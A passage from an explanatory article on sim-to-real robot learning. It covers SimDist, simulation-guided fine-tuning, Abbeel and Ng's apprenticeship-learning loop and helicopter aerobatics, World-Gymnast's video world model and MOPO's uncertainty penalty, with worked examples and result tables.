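The constants c₁ to c₃ balance the terms, and the last term applies only where the expert acted undisturbed. The reward and value terms push the encoder to keep information that matters for the task, such as the positions of the peg and the hole. No term requires it to keep the lighting or the colour of the table.

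On the real robot, a planner uses the world model to choose actions. For the four-legged robot, it starts with 450 random sequences of 25 actions and another 22 based on the imitation of the expert. Each sequence covers half a second. The planner scores a sequence by

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ²⁴r₂₄ + γ²⁵V(last state),

so V accounts for everything after the first half-second. It draws new sequences around the best ones, repeats this for eight rounds, sends the first action to the motors and plans again a fiftieth of a second later.

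The program uses the real trials to correct only the dynamics network, leaving the encoder, reward and value networks as they were after simulation. It compares the lists that the dynamics network predicted with the lists that the encoder produces from the real sensor readings, and adjusts the dynamics network to reduce the difference. Nobody has to score the real attempts, and failed attempts are as usable as successful ones. In the arm tasks, the team repeated the correction after every 20 attempts. ERNEST, the rover that climbed artificial Martian soil, also started with a world model from simulation.

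### Why a ranking may transfer when the dynamics do not

A simulator's values can be useful even though its dynamics are wrong, because the planner uses them mainly to compare possible futures. Say the simulator assigns a value of 2 to a peg far from the hole, 5 to a peg at the rim and 9 to a peg halfway in, while the true values are 1, 3 and 8. The planner would choose the same end state with either set, as long as the rewards on the way there are equal. It would choose wrongly if the simulator assigned a higher value to a jammed peg than to a free one. When the choice is between a safe, modest outcome and a risky, better one, the sizes of the values matter as well as their order.

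Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, several of whom later worked on SimDist, state a condition under which simulated values remain a good guide. They call the value function V *improvable* if every state s offers some action for which

r(s) + γ·E[V(s′)] ≥ V(s),

where s′ is the next state under the real dynamics and E is the average over possible outcomes. In words, at least one real action must do as well as the simulated value promised. If V(s) is 5, the reward is 0 and γ is 0.99, the robot needs an action that leads on average to a value of about 5.05 or more.

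Their example is a pendulum with friction that the simulator lacks. If the friction takes away 0.3 units of torque where the simulated policy would apply 1.0, the real motor can apply 1.3 and produce the same motion. The policy has to change, but the pendulum can still take the same path to the upright position, so following the values still leads there. The example sets no limit on the torque. A motor that can deliver only 1.2 units cannot reproduce the motion, and the condition may then fail even though the error in the dynamics is the same.

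### Results on an arm and a four-legged robot

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues tested SimDist on four real-world tasks. In two of them, a UR5e arm had to pick up a square peg and insert it into a hole, or pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. The objects started within a square that was either 2 cm or 35 cm on each side. In the other two, a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, had to cross 1.82 metres of sloping Teflon panels with slippery plastic wrapped around its feet, or walk three metres across memory foam.

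The team says 15 to 30 minutes of real data are needed, although its detailed results list 32.1 minutes for the foam and 35.7 for the slope. The table shows how many times the four-legged robot crossed successfully in five attempts at each of three speeds.

| Method | Teflon slope | Memory foam |
|---|---|---|
| SimDist, before real data | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Imitation of the simulated expert, before real data | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
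| SimDist, after real data | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| IQL, after real data | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| RLPD, after real data | 0 of 15 | not tested |

IQL and RLPD are reinforcement learning methods that keep adjusting the policy itself. Both started from a policy that imitated the expert, and both performed worse on the slope after training than before. On the foam, RLPD made the robot so unstable during learning that there is no final result for it. A robot can therefore lose a skill it brought from simulation while learning on real hardware.

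SimDist's own figures are good but rest on few attempts. Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18% at the 95% confidence level. The results show that the robot learned quickly but don't establish that it learned safely, because the team reports success and distance covered, not how often the robot fell while collecting its half-hour of data.

For the arm, the team compared SimDist with IQL, RLPD and Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning, each also given 20 human demonstrations, and with two imitation methods given 100. SimDist, which needed no demonstrations, typically succeeded about twice as often as the best of them. The gap was wider when the objects started in the larger square. As it learned from real data, SimDist also came to complete 1.5 to 2 times as many tasks per minute as before.

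To find out which parts of the pretraining mattered, the team trained reduced versions and ran them in simulation:

| Version | Peg, success rate | Table leg, success rate | Four-legged robot, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SimDist | 90% | 85% | 22.78 |
| Half the data | 72% | 61% | 22.73 |
| A tenth of the data | 6% | 2% | 19.38 |
| Expert recordings only, same amount | 10% | 5% | 16.68 |
| Reward and value predicted one step at a time | 82% | 60% | 19.47 |
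| Encoder must also reproduce the observations | 32% | 21% | 23.34 |

Without the mistakes, the success rate for the peg fell from 90% to 10%, although the amount of data was the same. A planner has to compare good actions with bad ones, and recordings of an expert contain almost no bad ones. Training the model to reproduce the observations greatly reduced the arm's performance but slightly improved that of the four-legged robot, which uses a height map of the terrain rather than camera images. These tests took place in the simulator, so they show what a model needs to work at all but provide little evidence of how well it transfers to a real robot.

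Further tests supported correcting only the dynamics. When the team let the encoder change too, the robot lost its ability completely, because the reward and value networks received lists unlike any they had trained on. Letting the value network change erased what it had learned in simulation.

Other projects have succeeded by changing different parts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, also pretrained a world model in simulation. They then adjusted the encoder and policy together on 15 or 30 real demonstrations per task, without changing the dynamics. Their arms succeeded in 32 of 40 real attempts, compared with 15 of 40 for the best alternative. In preparatory tests between two simulators, the gap consisted of errors in the measured position of an object or of the robot's mounting rail, not unfamiliar friction. It seems sensible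 to correct the part of the model where the simulator and the real world differ.

### Randomised physics and simulated values

*Domain randomisation* avoids learning on the real robot. The engineer trains one policy in many versions of the simulator, with different masses, friction or lighting, in the hope that the real world will look like one more version. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* gives two examples. Peng and colleagues varied damping, friction, and the masses and lengths of an arm's links, and the arm then pushed a real puck to its target without further training. James and colleagues varied lighting and textures, and their policy picked up real objects and put them in a basket with a 100% success rate.

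Training a policy only in simulation is attractive for safety because the real robot never explores. But without learning from real trials, the robot cannot improve a policy that turns out not to work. A policy that uses only current observations also has to choose the same action on all surfaces that look alike, so the robot may have to walk on concrete as if it were ice. A policy with memory can do better because it can infer friction from the robot's last few steps.

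The versions also differ only in quantities the simulator models. SimDist's expert trained with friction coefficients between 0.2 and 1.2, up to 3 kg of extra weight, and joints up to 10% stiffer or softer than normal. No combination of these settings makes a rigid floor behave like memory foam, and SimDist crossed the foam in only 5 of 15 attempts before it had real data.

Yin and colleagues found the same limit with a Franka arm that hammered a nail, inserted a table leg, and pushed a puck, a towel and a soft ball. Policies trained in randomised simulators did poorly, even when they had memory, and so did two methods that first fitted the simulator's parameters to real data. They conclude that no choice of parameters would have matched the real contact forces. They also found that every method took a long time to tune for real-world performance, so some of the alternatives might have done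 better with more tuning.

Their own method, Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning, continues reinforcement learning on the real robot but uses simulated values to give it more frequent feedback. It replaces the reward r at each step with

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

With γ at 0.99 and no other reward, an action that takes the hammer from a state with value 5 to one with value 6 earns a reward of 0.94. If the arm instead drops the hammer and ends up in a state with value 2, the reward is −3.02. The robot therefore gets feedback after every action instead of waiting until the nail is in.

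The method also looks only H steps ahead, where H was 1 in one version and 4 in another. The simulated values indicate where the robot should go, and the robot has to learn only the next few actions that take it there. A longer horizon would reduce the simulator's influence, but it would require more real data and let errors in a learned dynamics model build up over more steps.

Yin and colleagues prove that, for small H and an improvable value function, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

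γαH/(1 − γ) + γᴴε.

Here α is the error of the learned dynamics model and ε is the largest gap between simulated and true values. An earlier bound, which did not assume improvability, multiplied ε by γᴴ/(1 − γᴴ). With γ at 0.99 and H at 4, that factor is about 24, compared with 0.96 in this bound. Both bounds multiply α by 396, so even a short horizon needs an accurate model of the next few steps.

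Within an hour of real-world learning, the arm succeeded every time at hammering and pushing, although the simulator had represented both the towel and the ball as a hard puck. Its success rate at inserting the table leg reached 70% within two hours. When Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues used the method as a baseline for SimDist, it kept the skills from simulation but learned much more slowly than SimDist. SimDist's dynamics model can predict the results of many actions the robot has not tried, whereas the version of the earlier method they tested carries over only the values from simulation. In both comparisons, overlapping teams were testing their own newest method.

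### How a bad start shows in a test

If the simulator lacks some of the physics, the model's predictions go wrong in the same places and in the same direction each time. To find these errors, an engineer can record a real trial, keep it out of the training data, feed its actions into the model and compare the predicted states with the measured ones. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues did this for a walk on the Teflon slope. The model trained in simulation predicted that the front left foot would hold when the real foot slipped. After training on real data, the model predicted the slip, and its average error on the trial fell from 0.076 to 0.019.

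A model's average error can be low even if it misses a slip entirely, because the slip may take up only 10 of a trial's 500 steps. The engineer should therefore also look at the largest errors and where they occur. If those errors remain after more trials on the same surface, the model may lack a sensor reading that it needs.

Another response is to stay with movements that the simulator predicts well. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* describes a *transferability* approach, in which a program learns from a few real trials which policies behave alike in simulation and reality, and searches only among those. A four-legged robot learned to walk this way in about 10 real trials, and a six-legged robot with a damaged leg did so in 25. However, the program discards fast, dynamic gaits that might have worked well on the real robot.

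A planner can also turn small, random errors into large ones. Suppose 450 action sequences are each worth 10 points, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 13, so the planner picks that sequence, but the robot still collects only 10. Errors are larger where training data are thin, so the planner tends to pick untested actions. SimDist's broad mixture of simulated mistakes is meant to prevent this, and the poor results with expert recordings alone suggest that the problem occurs in practice.

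This failure may not appear in a test on recorded trials, because the planner did not use the current model to choose the actions in those trials. The engineer has to compare the score the model predicts for each chosen plan with the score the robot then achieves. If the predictions are repeatedly too high, and the gap widens when the planner considers more candidates, the planner is exploiting errors in the model. One remedy is to subtract reward where several models or simulators disagree.

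When the rewards or values are wrong, the robot moves as the model predicted and reaches a state with a high predicted value, but does not complete the task. More real data does not help, because SimDist uses it only to correct the dynamics. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that performance can stop improving when the values learned in simulation no longer distinguish good real states from better ones. They suggest selectively updating the value network, which would bring back some of the difficulty they avoided by freezing it.

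To check the ranking directly, they recorded the predicted value during a successful and a failed attempt to insert the peg, both from the same starting position. The value rose steadily in the successful attempt and dropped sharply in the failed one when the arm let go of the peg. An engineer can repeat this check with any failure on the list of harmful events, provided people can stage it safely.

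Slow damage is harder to check for. If the simulated reward has no term for gear wear, a gait that ruins the gear keeps its high score no matter how many real trials the robot completes. The dynamics model may predict every step correctly until the gear breaks, so the engineer needs a separate measurement, such as motor temperature or play in the joint.

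## Learning dynamics from demonstrations and optimising in simulation

For some machines, nobody can write a good simulator in advance. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that no textbook model accurately predicts how a helicopter will fly from its dimensions and specifications alone. Expert pilots can still fly helicopters reliably, and recordings of their flights show how the aircraft responds to the controls in the states that matter for the task. Engineers can fit a dynamics model to these recordings and optimise a policy in the model before letting a computer fly the helicopter.

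### The 2005 loop

Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. The engineer chooses a permitted shortfall α, and the algorithm should end with a policy whose expected total reward per trial is at most α below the teacher's. It works as follows:

1. A teacher does the task in a number of trials. The program records every state and action, and averages the total rewards to estimate how well the teacher performs.
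2. The program fits a dynamics model to all the data recorded so far.
3. It finds a policy that comes within α/8 of the best possible reward in that model.
4. The robot runs this policy for a fixed number of trials, which the program also records.
5. If the robot's average reward is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, the program stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the new data.

When there are few enough states to list, the program fits the model by counting outcomes. If full torque in some state led to a particular neighbour in 7 of 10 recorded tries, the model gives that neighbour a probability of 0.7. When the dynamics have the form A·φ(x) + B·u, the program uses regression to find the matrices A and B that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty for large entries.

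The loop never sends the robot to a state merely because that state is unknown. Abbeel and Ng expect a client who pays for each experiment to accept this more readily than deliberate exploration, because every trial is the engineer's best current attempt at the task. They also compare the loop to ordinary control engineering. When a controller works in simulation but fails on the machine, the designer usually adjusts the simulator by hand until it predicts the failure. The loop does this automatically by adding the failed trials to the data.

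### Copying the teacher's actions

A simpler use of a demonstration is to train a policy to reproduce the teacher's action in each state. This needs neither a reward function nor a dynamics model. According to Abbeel and Ng, it has worked in various applications, but it may require careful choice of the policy's form and generally lacks strong performance guarantees.

A copied policy runs into difficulty when the robot drifts away from the recorded states. If a gust tilts a helicopter 10 degrees further than in any recording, the policy has to extrapolate from the pilot's recorded reactions. A planner with a dynamics model extrapolates the effects of gravity and rotor thrust instead, which are often more regular than a person's habits. The planner can then compute a recovery that the pilot never demonstrated.

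The teacher does not have to be good at the task. The proof requires the first model to be accurate for at least one good policy, so a few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough. Even if all the demonstrations are bad, they can be enough if they pass through the states a good policy would visit. For example, a novice helicopter pilot who keeps overshooting the hovering point still flies through it many times. A program that copied the pilot would overshoot too, but a model fitted to the flights could predict how the helicopter behaves near that point, and a planner could use those predictions to stop there.

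The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* explains why a teacher can save so much experience. If a task requires one particular sequence of actions, a novice may memorise it after a single demonstration, but would need experience exponential in the sequence's length to discover it by accident. The post also criticises step 3 of the loop for finding an approximate policy for an approximate model, since learning methods should generally avoid such "double approximation". It asks whether fitting and optimising could become a single step. The concern is serious because an optimiser can favour actions whose value the model overestimates.

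### How far the model can mislead

By the Simulation Lemma, the total reward that a model predicts for a policy differs from the real one by at most

H²·ε·Rmax + η·H·Rmax.

As before, H is the number of steps in a trial, Rmax is the largest reward for one step, ε is the largest error in the transition probabilities within a set of well-modelled state-action pairs, and η is the chance that the robot leaves this set during a trial.

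With H = 100, ε = 0.001, η = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 10 + 1 = 11, out of a possible total reward of about 100. For a trial of 20 steps with the same ε and η, the bound was 0.6 out of about 20. Making the trial five times as long raises the bound from 3% of the possible total reward to 11%.

The square of H comes from the way errors accumulate. If the model and the robot start in the same state and run side by side, the chance that they diverge is at most 0.1% at each step, so the chance that they have diverged is at most 5% after 50 steps and 10% after 100. Once they diverge, their rewards can differ by up to 1 at every step. The expected difference in total reward is therefore at most the sum of 0.1% for the first step, 0.2% for the second and so on up to 10%, which is about 5. The lemma gives a looser bound of 10.

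The remaining 1 point comes from η, because the lemma counts all 100 points as lost in the one trial in a hundred that leaves the well-modelled set. This matters for safety because η refers to the real robot. A policy may stay well inside the set in every simulated trial and still leave it on the first windy day, and the engineer can measure how often that happens only by flying.

### Why the loop must end

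Suppose the teacher averages 80 points per trial, and the fitted model also predicts about 80 for the teacher's policy. The optimiser's search includes the teacher's policy, so the policy it selects must score at least about as much in the model, say 85. On the robot, that policy earns only 50. The model has overestimated it by 35 points, far more than the lemma's bound of 11 for a policy that almost always stays in the well-modelled set.

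The failed policy must therefore have visited badly modelled state-action pairs with at least some minimum probability, and its trials supply data about them. A finite system has a limited number of pairs, and each needs a limited number of visits before its transition probabilities are accurate. After enough failures, no badly modelled pairs remain that could cause another failure.

This argument works only if the model's estimate of the teacher's performance stays accurate as data from failed trials are added. When the program counts outcomes separately for each state-action pair, data about one pair do not affect predictions for another. But in the law A·φ(x) + B·u, the same coefficients apply everywhere, so data from a wild manoeuvre also change the predictions for gentle flight. Abbeel and Ng prove that this is very unlikely to do lasting harm, even if an adversary chose where the extra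 data came from. After the demonstrations, the true coefficients fit the data better than any seriously wrong ones, by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Only chance noise could close this margin, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the margin grows.

The proof for the linear law then compares two growth rates. As long as the loop continues, the number of large prediction errors must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But the number that can occur before the regression corrects the model grows only as about the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a hundred times as many rounds, there would have to be a hundred times as many large errors, but only about ten times as many could occur, so the loop must eventually stop.

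All of this assumes that some setting of the coefficients is correct. If the motion depends on something the state leaves out, such as the air already swirling around the rotor, more data may never make the model accurate. In that case, the proof no longer shows that the loop will end.

### A polynomial number of demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations, the number of trials per policy and the number of rounds are all polynomial in the relevant quantities. For a system with |S| states and |A| actions, the following number of demonstrations is sufficient:

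(4096·|S|³·|A|·H⁵·Rmax³/α³) · log(256·H²·Rmax·|S|³·|A|/(δα)),

where δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. Take a toy system with 10 states, 2 actions, trials of 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1 per step, α = 1 and δ = 0.1. The first factor is about 8.2 × 10¹¹ and the logarithm is about 20, so the formula asks for roughly 1.6 × 10¹³ demonstrations. At 20 actions a second, each one takes half a second, and the teacher would be busy for about 260,000 years.

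A polynomial number can still be very large. Doubling the number of states multiplies the first factor by 8, and doubling the length of a trial multiplies it by 32. This growth is far slower than exponential, but the fifth power and the leading constant of 4,096 make the number impractically large even for a toy problem. The formula gives a number that is sufficient in the worst case, and real systems may need very few demonstrations. The Stanford team typically recorded about ten for each helicopter manoeuvre.

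### Failed policies and crashes

The theorem limits how many unsuccessful policies the robot has to try. For the toy system, the limit is about 7.6 × 10¹² policies, and the proof requires around 436,000 trials of each, which would take two and a half days per policy. The theorem sets no limit on the number of crashes. A crash counts only as a trial with a low reward, and the next trial starts as if nothing had happened. The algorithm has no safety cost or safety budget.

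The proof shows that the loop explores incidentally. Every policy that falls clearly short must have taken the robot into badly modelled states, and the program learns about a hazard there when the robot runs into it. If a pilot always stays above 10 metres, for example, the recordings contain no contact with the ground, and a model fitted to them may predict that the helicopter can keep flying below ground level. If the reward favours a short path, the optimiser might then choose one that passes through a hill.

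Abbeel and Ng call their algorithm much safer to try on a helicopter than E3, but they base this on their experience that exploitation policies "tend to be more benign". A plausible reason is that the model predicts high rewards near the teacher's states, because the teacher earned them there, so the best policy in the model will often stay close by. But if the model wrongly predicts a higher reward elsewhere, the best policy in the model may go there instead. An uncertainty penalty makes the optimiser less likely to choose such a policy by subtracting reward where the model has little data.

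### The Stanford helicopters

Real helicopters were a demanding test of the approach. Before the 2005 theorem, Ng, Kim and colleagues, in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, had fitted a model to flight data and used it to optimise controllers for hovering and several manoeuvres from a competition for radio-controlled helicopters. *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* (2004) used the same steps to keep a helicopter flying upside down. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, added the first autonomous forward flip and sideways roll at low speed, and two kinds of "funnel", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle while pitched steeply forwards or backwards.

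The 2010 paper describes the mature method. The aircraft were competition models about 1.4 metres long that weighed about 5 kg before the team added its instruments. A computer on the ground combined readings from onboard motion sensors with positions from two or more cameras, and sent new commands 20 times a second.

To collect data for a first model, the pilot flew for 20 minutes while the computer logged the flight 100 times a second. He included sudden steps on each control stick, because these reveal the aircraft's response with less data. This was still exploration, but a human pilot did it and could judge how far to go. The team could reuse this model for every manoeuvre.

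The model combines known physics with unknown coefficients. Gravity and the geometry of a rotating body come from textbooks. Drag and the effect of the controls come from the data. For example, the model predicts the helicopter's acceleration in roll as

B·p + C·u + D + noise,

where p is the current rate of roll and u is the position of the stick that controls it. With invented values of −5 for B, 20 for C and 0 for D, half a stick's movement produces an acceleration of 10 radians per second squared at first, which falls to zero as the roll reaches 2 radians per second. The complete model has only 15 such coefficients. It assumes that each control affects one axis only, which Abbeel and colleagues say is known to be untrue, but it was good enough for hovering, slow flight and funnels.

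In violent manoeuvres, the predicted vertical acceleration was sometimes wrong by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity. The team blamed the description of the state, which contained the helicopter's position, orientation and speeds but not the moving air around it or the bending of its blades. These are hard to measure. Instead of adding them to the state, the team used the fact that a pilot who repeats a manoeuvre stirs up the air in much the same way each time. They fitted a separate set of coefficients for each moment of the manoeuvre, giving a data point recorded at time t′ the weight

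exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²)

in the model for time t. The width σ was between one and two seconds. With σ at one second, a measurement from one second away counts for 37% of its full weight, and one from three seconds away counts for almost nothing. Such a model is accurate along one path through the air and makes no claim to be accurate elsewhere.

The team also needed a target path. They first tried to write one by hand, but the helicopter's dynamics often made such paths impossible to fly. So the pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept roughly the best five flights. Their program treated each flight as an imperfect copy of one intended path, stretched or compressed in time, and searched for the path and timings that best fit all the flights. Averaging the positions would not have worked, because two flips never take exactly the same time and the average of several flyable paths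 may not be flyable. The engineers could also add advice such as "a flip should stay in one place".

The planner that flew the path penalised deviations from it and abrupt changes in the controls. It optimised the whole flight in advance and then replanned the next two seconds at every control step. If the new plan was not ready in time, the computer used the one made in advance. After an unsatisfactory flight, the team added its recording to the data and optimised again, as in the 2005 loop.

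Abbeel and colleagues could teach a helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. It flew loops, continuous flips and rolls, and two complete airshows. During the first computer-controlled run of one airshow, the root mean square position error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 3.29 metres. Adding flight data to the model reduced the error to 1.75 metres. Hand-written paths had repeatedly failed for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail down, but the learned path worked on the first attempt. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. A program that only copied his actions would have been unlikely to do so.

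In a separate experiment, the helicopter landed with its engine disabled. In this manoeuvre, called autorotation, air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning, and if the rotor slows too much, the helicopter will probably crash. Large stick movements provide good data in powered flight, but they also slow the rotor, so the pilot made only small, gentle ones during autorotation. The team estimated most of the coefficients from powered flight, where larger movements were safer. The computer then made 25 landings without any damage. This is impressive for a manoeuvre that allows only one attempt, although the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11% at the 95% confidence level.

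In all of these flights, the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter, and releasing it gave him control at once. The flights show that the method works under an expert's supervision. They do not confirm the theorem, because Abbeel and colleagues consider its assumption that a correct setting of the coefficients exists "highly unlikely to hold true" for a helicopter.

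### When no setting of the model is right

An engineer can also get good results from a crude model. *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, 2006), summarised on Stanford University's project page, presents an algorithm that does this. It measures how well a policy performs in real trials and uses the model only to work out how to change the policy.

Suppose a toy car has to finish a turn 100 cm to the left of its starting line. In the model, each degree of steering moves the finishing point 10 cm to the left. In reality, each degree moves it only 8 cm, and the carpet pushes the car 30 cm to the right. Steering 10 degrees would be correct in the model, but the real car finishes at 50 cm. Using the model to correct the remaining 50 cm adds 5 degrees, and the car reaches 90 cm. One more degree brings it to 98 cm. The model leaves out the carpet's effect,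 but its 10 cm per degree is close enough to the real 8 cm that each correction removes 80% of the error.

The method fails when the suggested changes are badly wrong. If each degree really moved the car 25 cm, the first attempt would overshoot by 120 cm, the corrected one would miss by 180 cm on the other side, and the errors would keep growing. A real car or helicopter might not survive many such corrections, so the first changes should be small.

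The University of Washington's lecture notes on the method, *Iterative Learning Control*, state that algorithms that improve a policy from real trials alone generally need many of them. Stanford's page reports near-optimal real performance from a crude model and a few trials, and illustrates the algorithm with a radio-controlled car and a flight simulator. The team later applied an extension of it to the helicopter. Unlike the 2005 loop, the method does not produce a model that is useful for other tasks, but it can succeed where no amount of data would make the model correct.

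### World-Gymnast

Predicting what a camera will see when an arm opens a drawer takes a much larger model than one with 15 coefficients. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used WorldGym, a video world model with 600 million parameters that learned from recordings of real robots. Given the current image and a sequence of actions, WorldGym predicts the images that follow. The policy was a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into commands for the arm. It had first learned to copy human demonstrations.

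Training starts from a single image and an instruction such as "put the eggplant into the blue sink". The policy acts for up to 40 steps in the generated video, and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that can interpret images, judges whether the arm completed the task. The program makes eight such attempts at a time and scores each one by

(r − μ)/s,

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight results. If two attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.62 and each failure about −0.54. The program then makes the actions from the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the policy needs some competence from its demonstrations before this training can help.

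Sharma and colleagues made the policy's actions more random during training so that it would try more variations. Random actions could break something on a real arm, but in a generated video they only use computing time. They then tested the policy on real WidowX arms, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of the same kind of robot. They also trained a version to copy the starting policy's successful attempts in the world model. The table shows the success rates on the real arms.

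| Task | Demonstrations only | Copying generated successes | Trained in SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 29% | 45% | 67.5% |

The paper's headline claim of an 18-fold improvement over demonstrations comes from the blue sink task, where the demonstration policy hardly ever succeeded. On average, World-Gymnast's success rate was a little more than twice that policy's. Training in the SIMPLER simulator worked better for closing the drawer, though the 12-point difference could be chance given the number of attempts. World-Gymnast did better on the other tasks, even though SIMPLER included digital copies of all four test scenes and World-Gymnast had trained on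 none of them. The comparison is not quite even, because the policy completed so few tasks in SIMPLER that the team had to reward partial progress there.

Two of the policies, one trained by copying and the other by optimising, learned from different attempts in the same world model. The first copied successful attempts by the original policy and did no better on average than that policy. The second, World-Gymnast, learned from the successes and failures of its own attempts throughout training and improved greatly. Sharma and colleagues suggest that copying is more vulnerable to errors in the video and in the judgement of success.

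Like Abbeel and Ng, the team also used real attempts to improve the world model, and then trained the policy further in it. They recorded about 100 attempts at each task, and after this training the policy closed the drawer in 95% of real attempts. In another experiment, they trained the policy in the world model from the starting images of the four test scenes, without any real attempts. This raised the success rate for closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but performance at the other tasks generally fell.

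This training is safer because the arm does not move. But the world model is unreliable when the first image is unlike its training data, and the judge can score a failure as a success. If the video shows an eggplant sticking to an open gripper, the policy may learn not to close the gripper. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit such unrealistic physics, and they call for rigorous safety checks before any safety-critical use. Before the real tests, they checked the policy with another run in WorldGym, which would repeat any error the world model had introduced during training. A success rate also does not distinguish between an arm that gently misses the eggplant and one that strikes the sink.

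### Choosing a simulator, demonstrations or both

Demonstrations are the better starting point when a person can operate the machine safely and its physics is hard to write down. Helicopters meet both conditions, and so do many household tasks with a robot arm. For those tasks, a hand-built simulator needs a new model of every object and scene, while World-Gymnast needs one photograph and an instruction. A human pilot caused the Stanford project's first crash while collecting data, so the engineer has to be sure that the person can operate the machine safely.

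A simulator is preferable when nobody can demonstrate the task. A person can steer a four-legged robot but cannot command all its joints fifty times a second. Simulation is also the only acceptable source of some failures, such as a robot falling down a flight of stairs. Demonstrations contain few mistakes, and SimDist's poor results with expert recordings alone suggest that this is a weakness. The Stanford pilot partly made up for this with sudden stick movements. The 2005 loop gets the missing failures from the real robot, which risks damaging it.

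Many successful projects use both. The helicopter model took its equations from physics and its coefficients from a pilot's flights, so 20 minutes of data were enough for a first version. In *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016) observe that a policy from simulation often fails on a real robot even though the gist of its behaviour remains valid. They therefore use the simulator to supply the path and an inverse dynamics model, learned from real data, to determine the motor commands. This model takes the current state and a desired next state and returns the action that connects them. The method can correct for unexpected friction in a robot's joints, but not for a planned path that is physically impossible.

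The thesis *Learning and control with inaccurate models* uses several inaccurate simulation models to find a family of policies that work in all of them, then searches only this family on the real robot. It also combines recorded trajectories with such models and reports better performance than with either alone. Its methods enabled a four-legged robot to walk, trot and jump across difficult terrain.

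If both a simulator and recorded demonstrations are available, the engineer can keep one demonstration out of the training data and compare how well the simulator and the learned model predict it. If the simulator is accurate except when the gripper touches an object, it can supply the free movements, and the demonstrations can concentrate on contact. However, the comparison covers only the states the demonstrator visited, and a careful demonstrator avoids the states where a wrong prediction would do the most damage.

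## Penalising states the data do not cover

A policy optimised in a learned model often ends up in states that a careful demonstrator avoided. This happens because the optimiser favours gaits whose performance the model overestimates, including some that would topple the robot. A planner picks overrated action sequences for the same reason.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained three world models of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, on recordings of faultless walking, and then trained a policy in each. The models predicted returns (total rewards) of 3.79 to 5.13 for these policies, but all three policies fell in every episode when tested in a separate physics simulator. A policy trained in a better world model had a predicted return of only 2.07 and fell in 10% of episodes. Inside their models, the failed policies had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from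 the recorded data as a policy known to walk well.

With an uncertainty penalty, the optimiser picks an unfamiliar policy only if it looks much better than familiar ones. This matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed set of recordings and no real trials correct the model before the finished policy runs.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The simplest penalty comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, short for Model-based Offline Policy Optimization. They replace the reward r for taking action a in state s with

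r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for that state-action pair and λ sets how heavily the error counts. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the reduced reward inside the model.

For example, a robot can follow plan A, with a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 1, or plan B, with a predicted return of 14 and a total uncertainty of 6. It can also stand still, which earns 2 with no uncertainty. If the penalty is λ per unit of uncertainty, A and B tie when 10 − λ = 14 − 6λ, which gives λ = 0.8.

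| λ | Plan A | Plan B | Stand still | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 2 | B |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 11 | 2 | B |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 2 | A or B |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | A |
| 9 | 1 | −40 | 2 | Stand still |

Whether a λ of 1 is a good choice depends on facts the model does not contain. The penalty makes the robot choose plan A over plan B. If plan A would really earn 9.5 and plan B 12, the robot earns 2.5 points less than it could have, but if plan B would end in a fall, the robot avoids it.

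Yu and colleagues derive the penalty from an exact expression for the model's error. For each state-action pair the policy visits in the model, G(s, a) is the true long-run value of the next state the model predicts minus that of the next state the robot would actually reach, both averaged over possible outcomes. The policy's real return equals its return in the model minus γ times the discounted sum of G over those pairs. If the model predicts that a foot will hold, leading to a state worth 50, but the foot slips and the robot reaches a state worth 30, then G is 20. With γ at 0.99, this step inflates the predicted return by 19.8.

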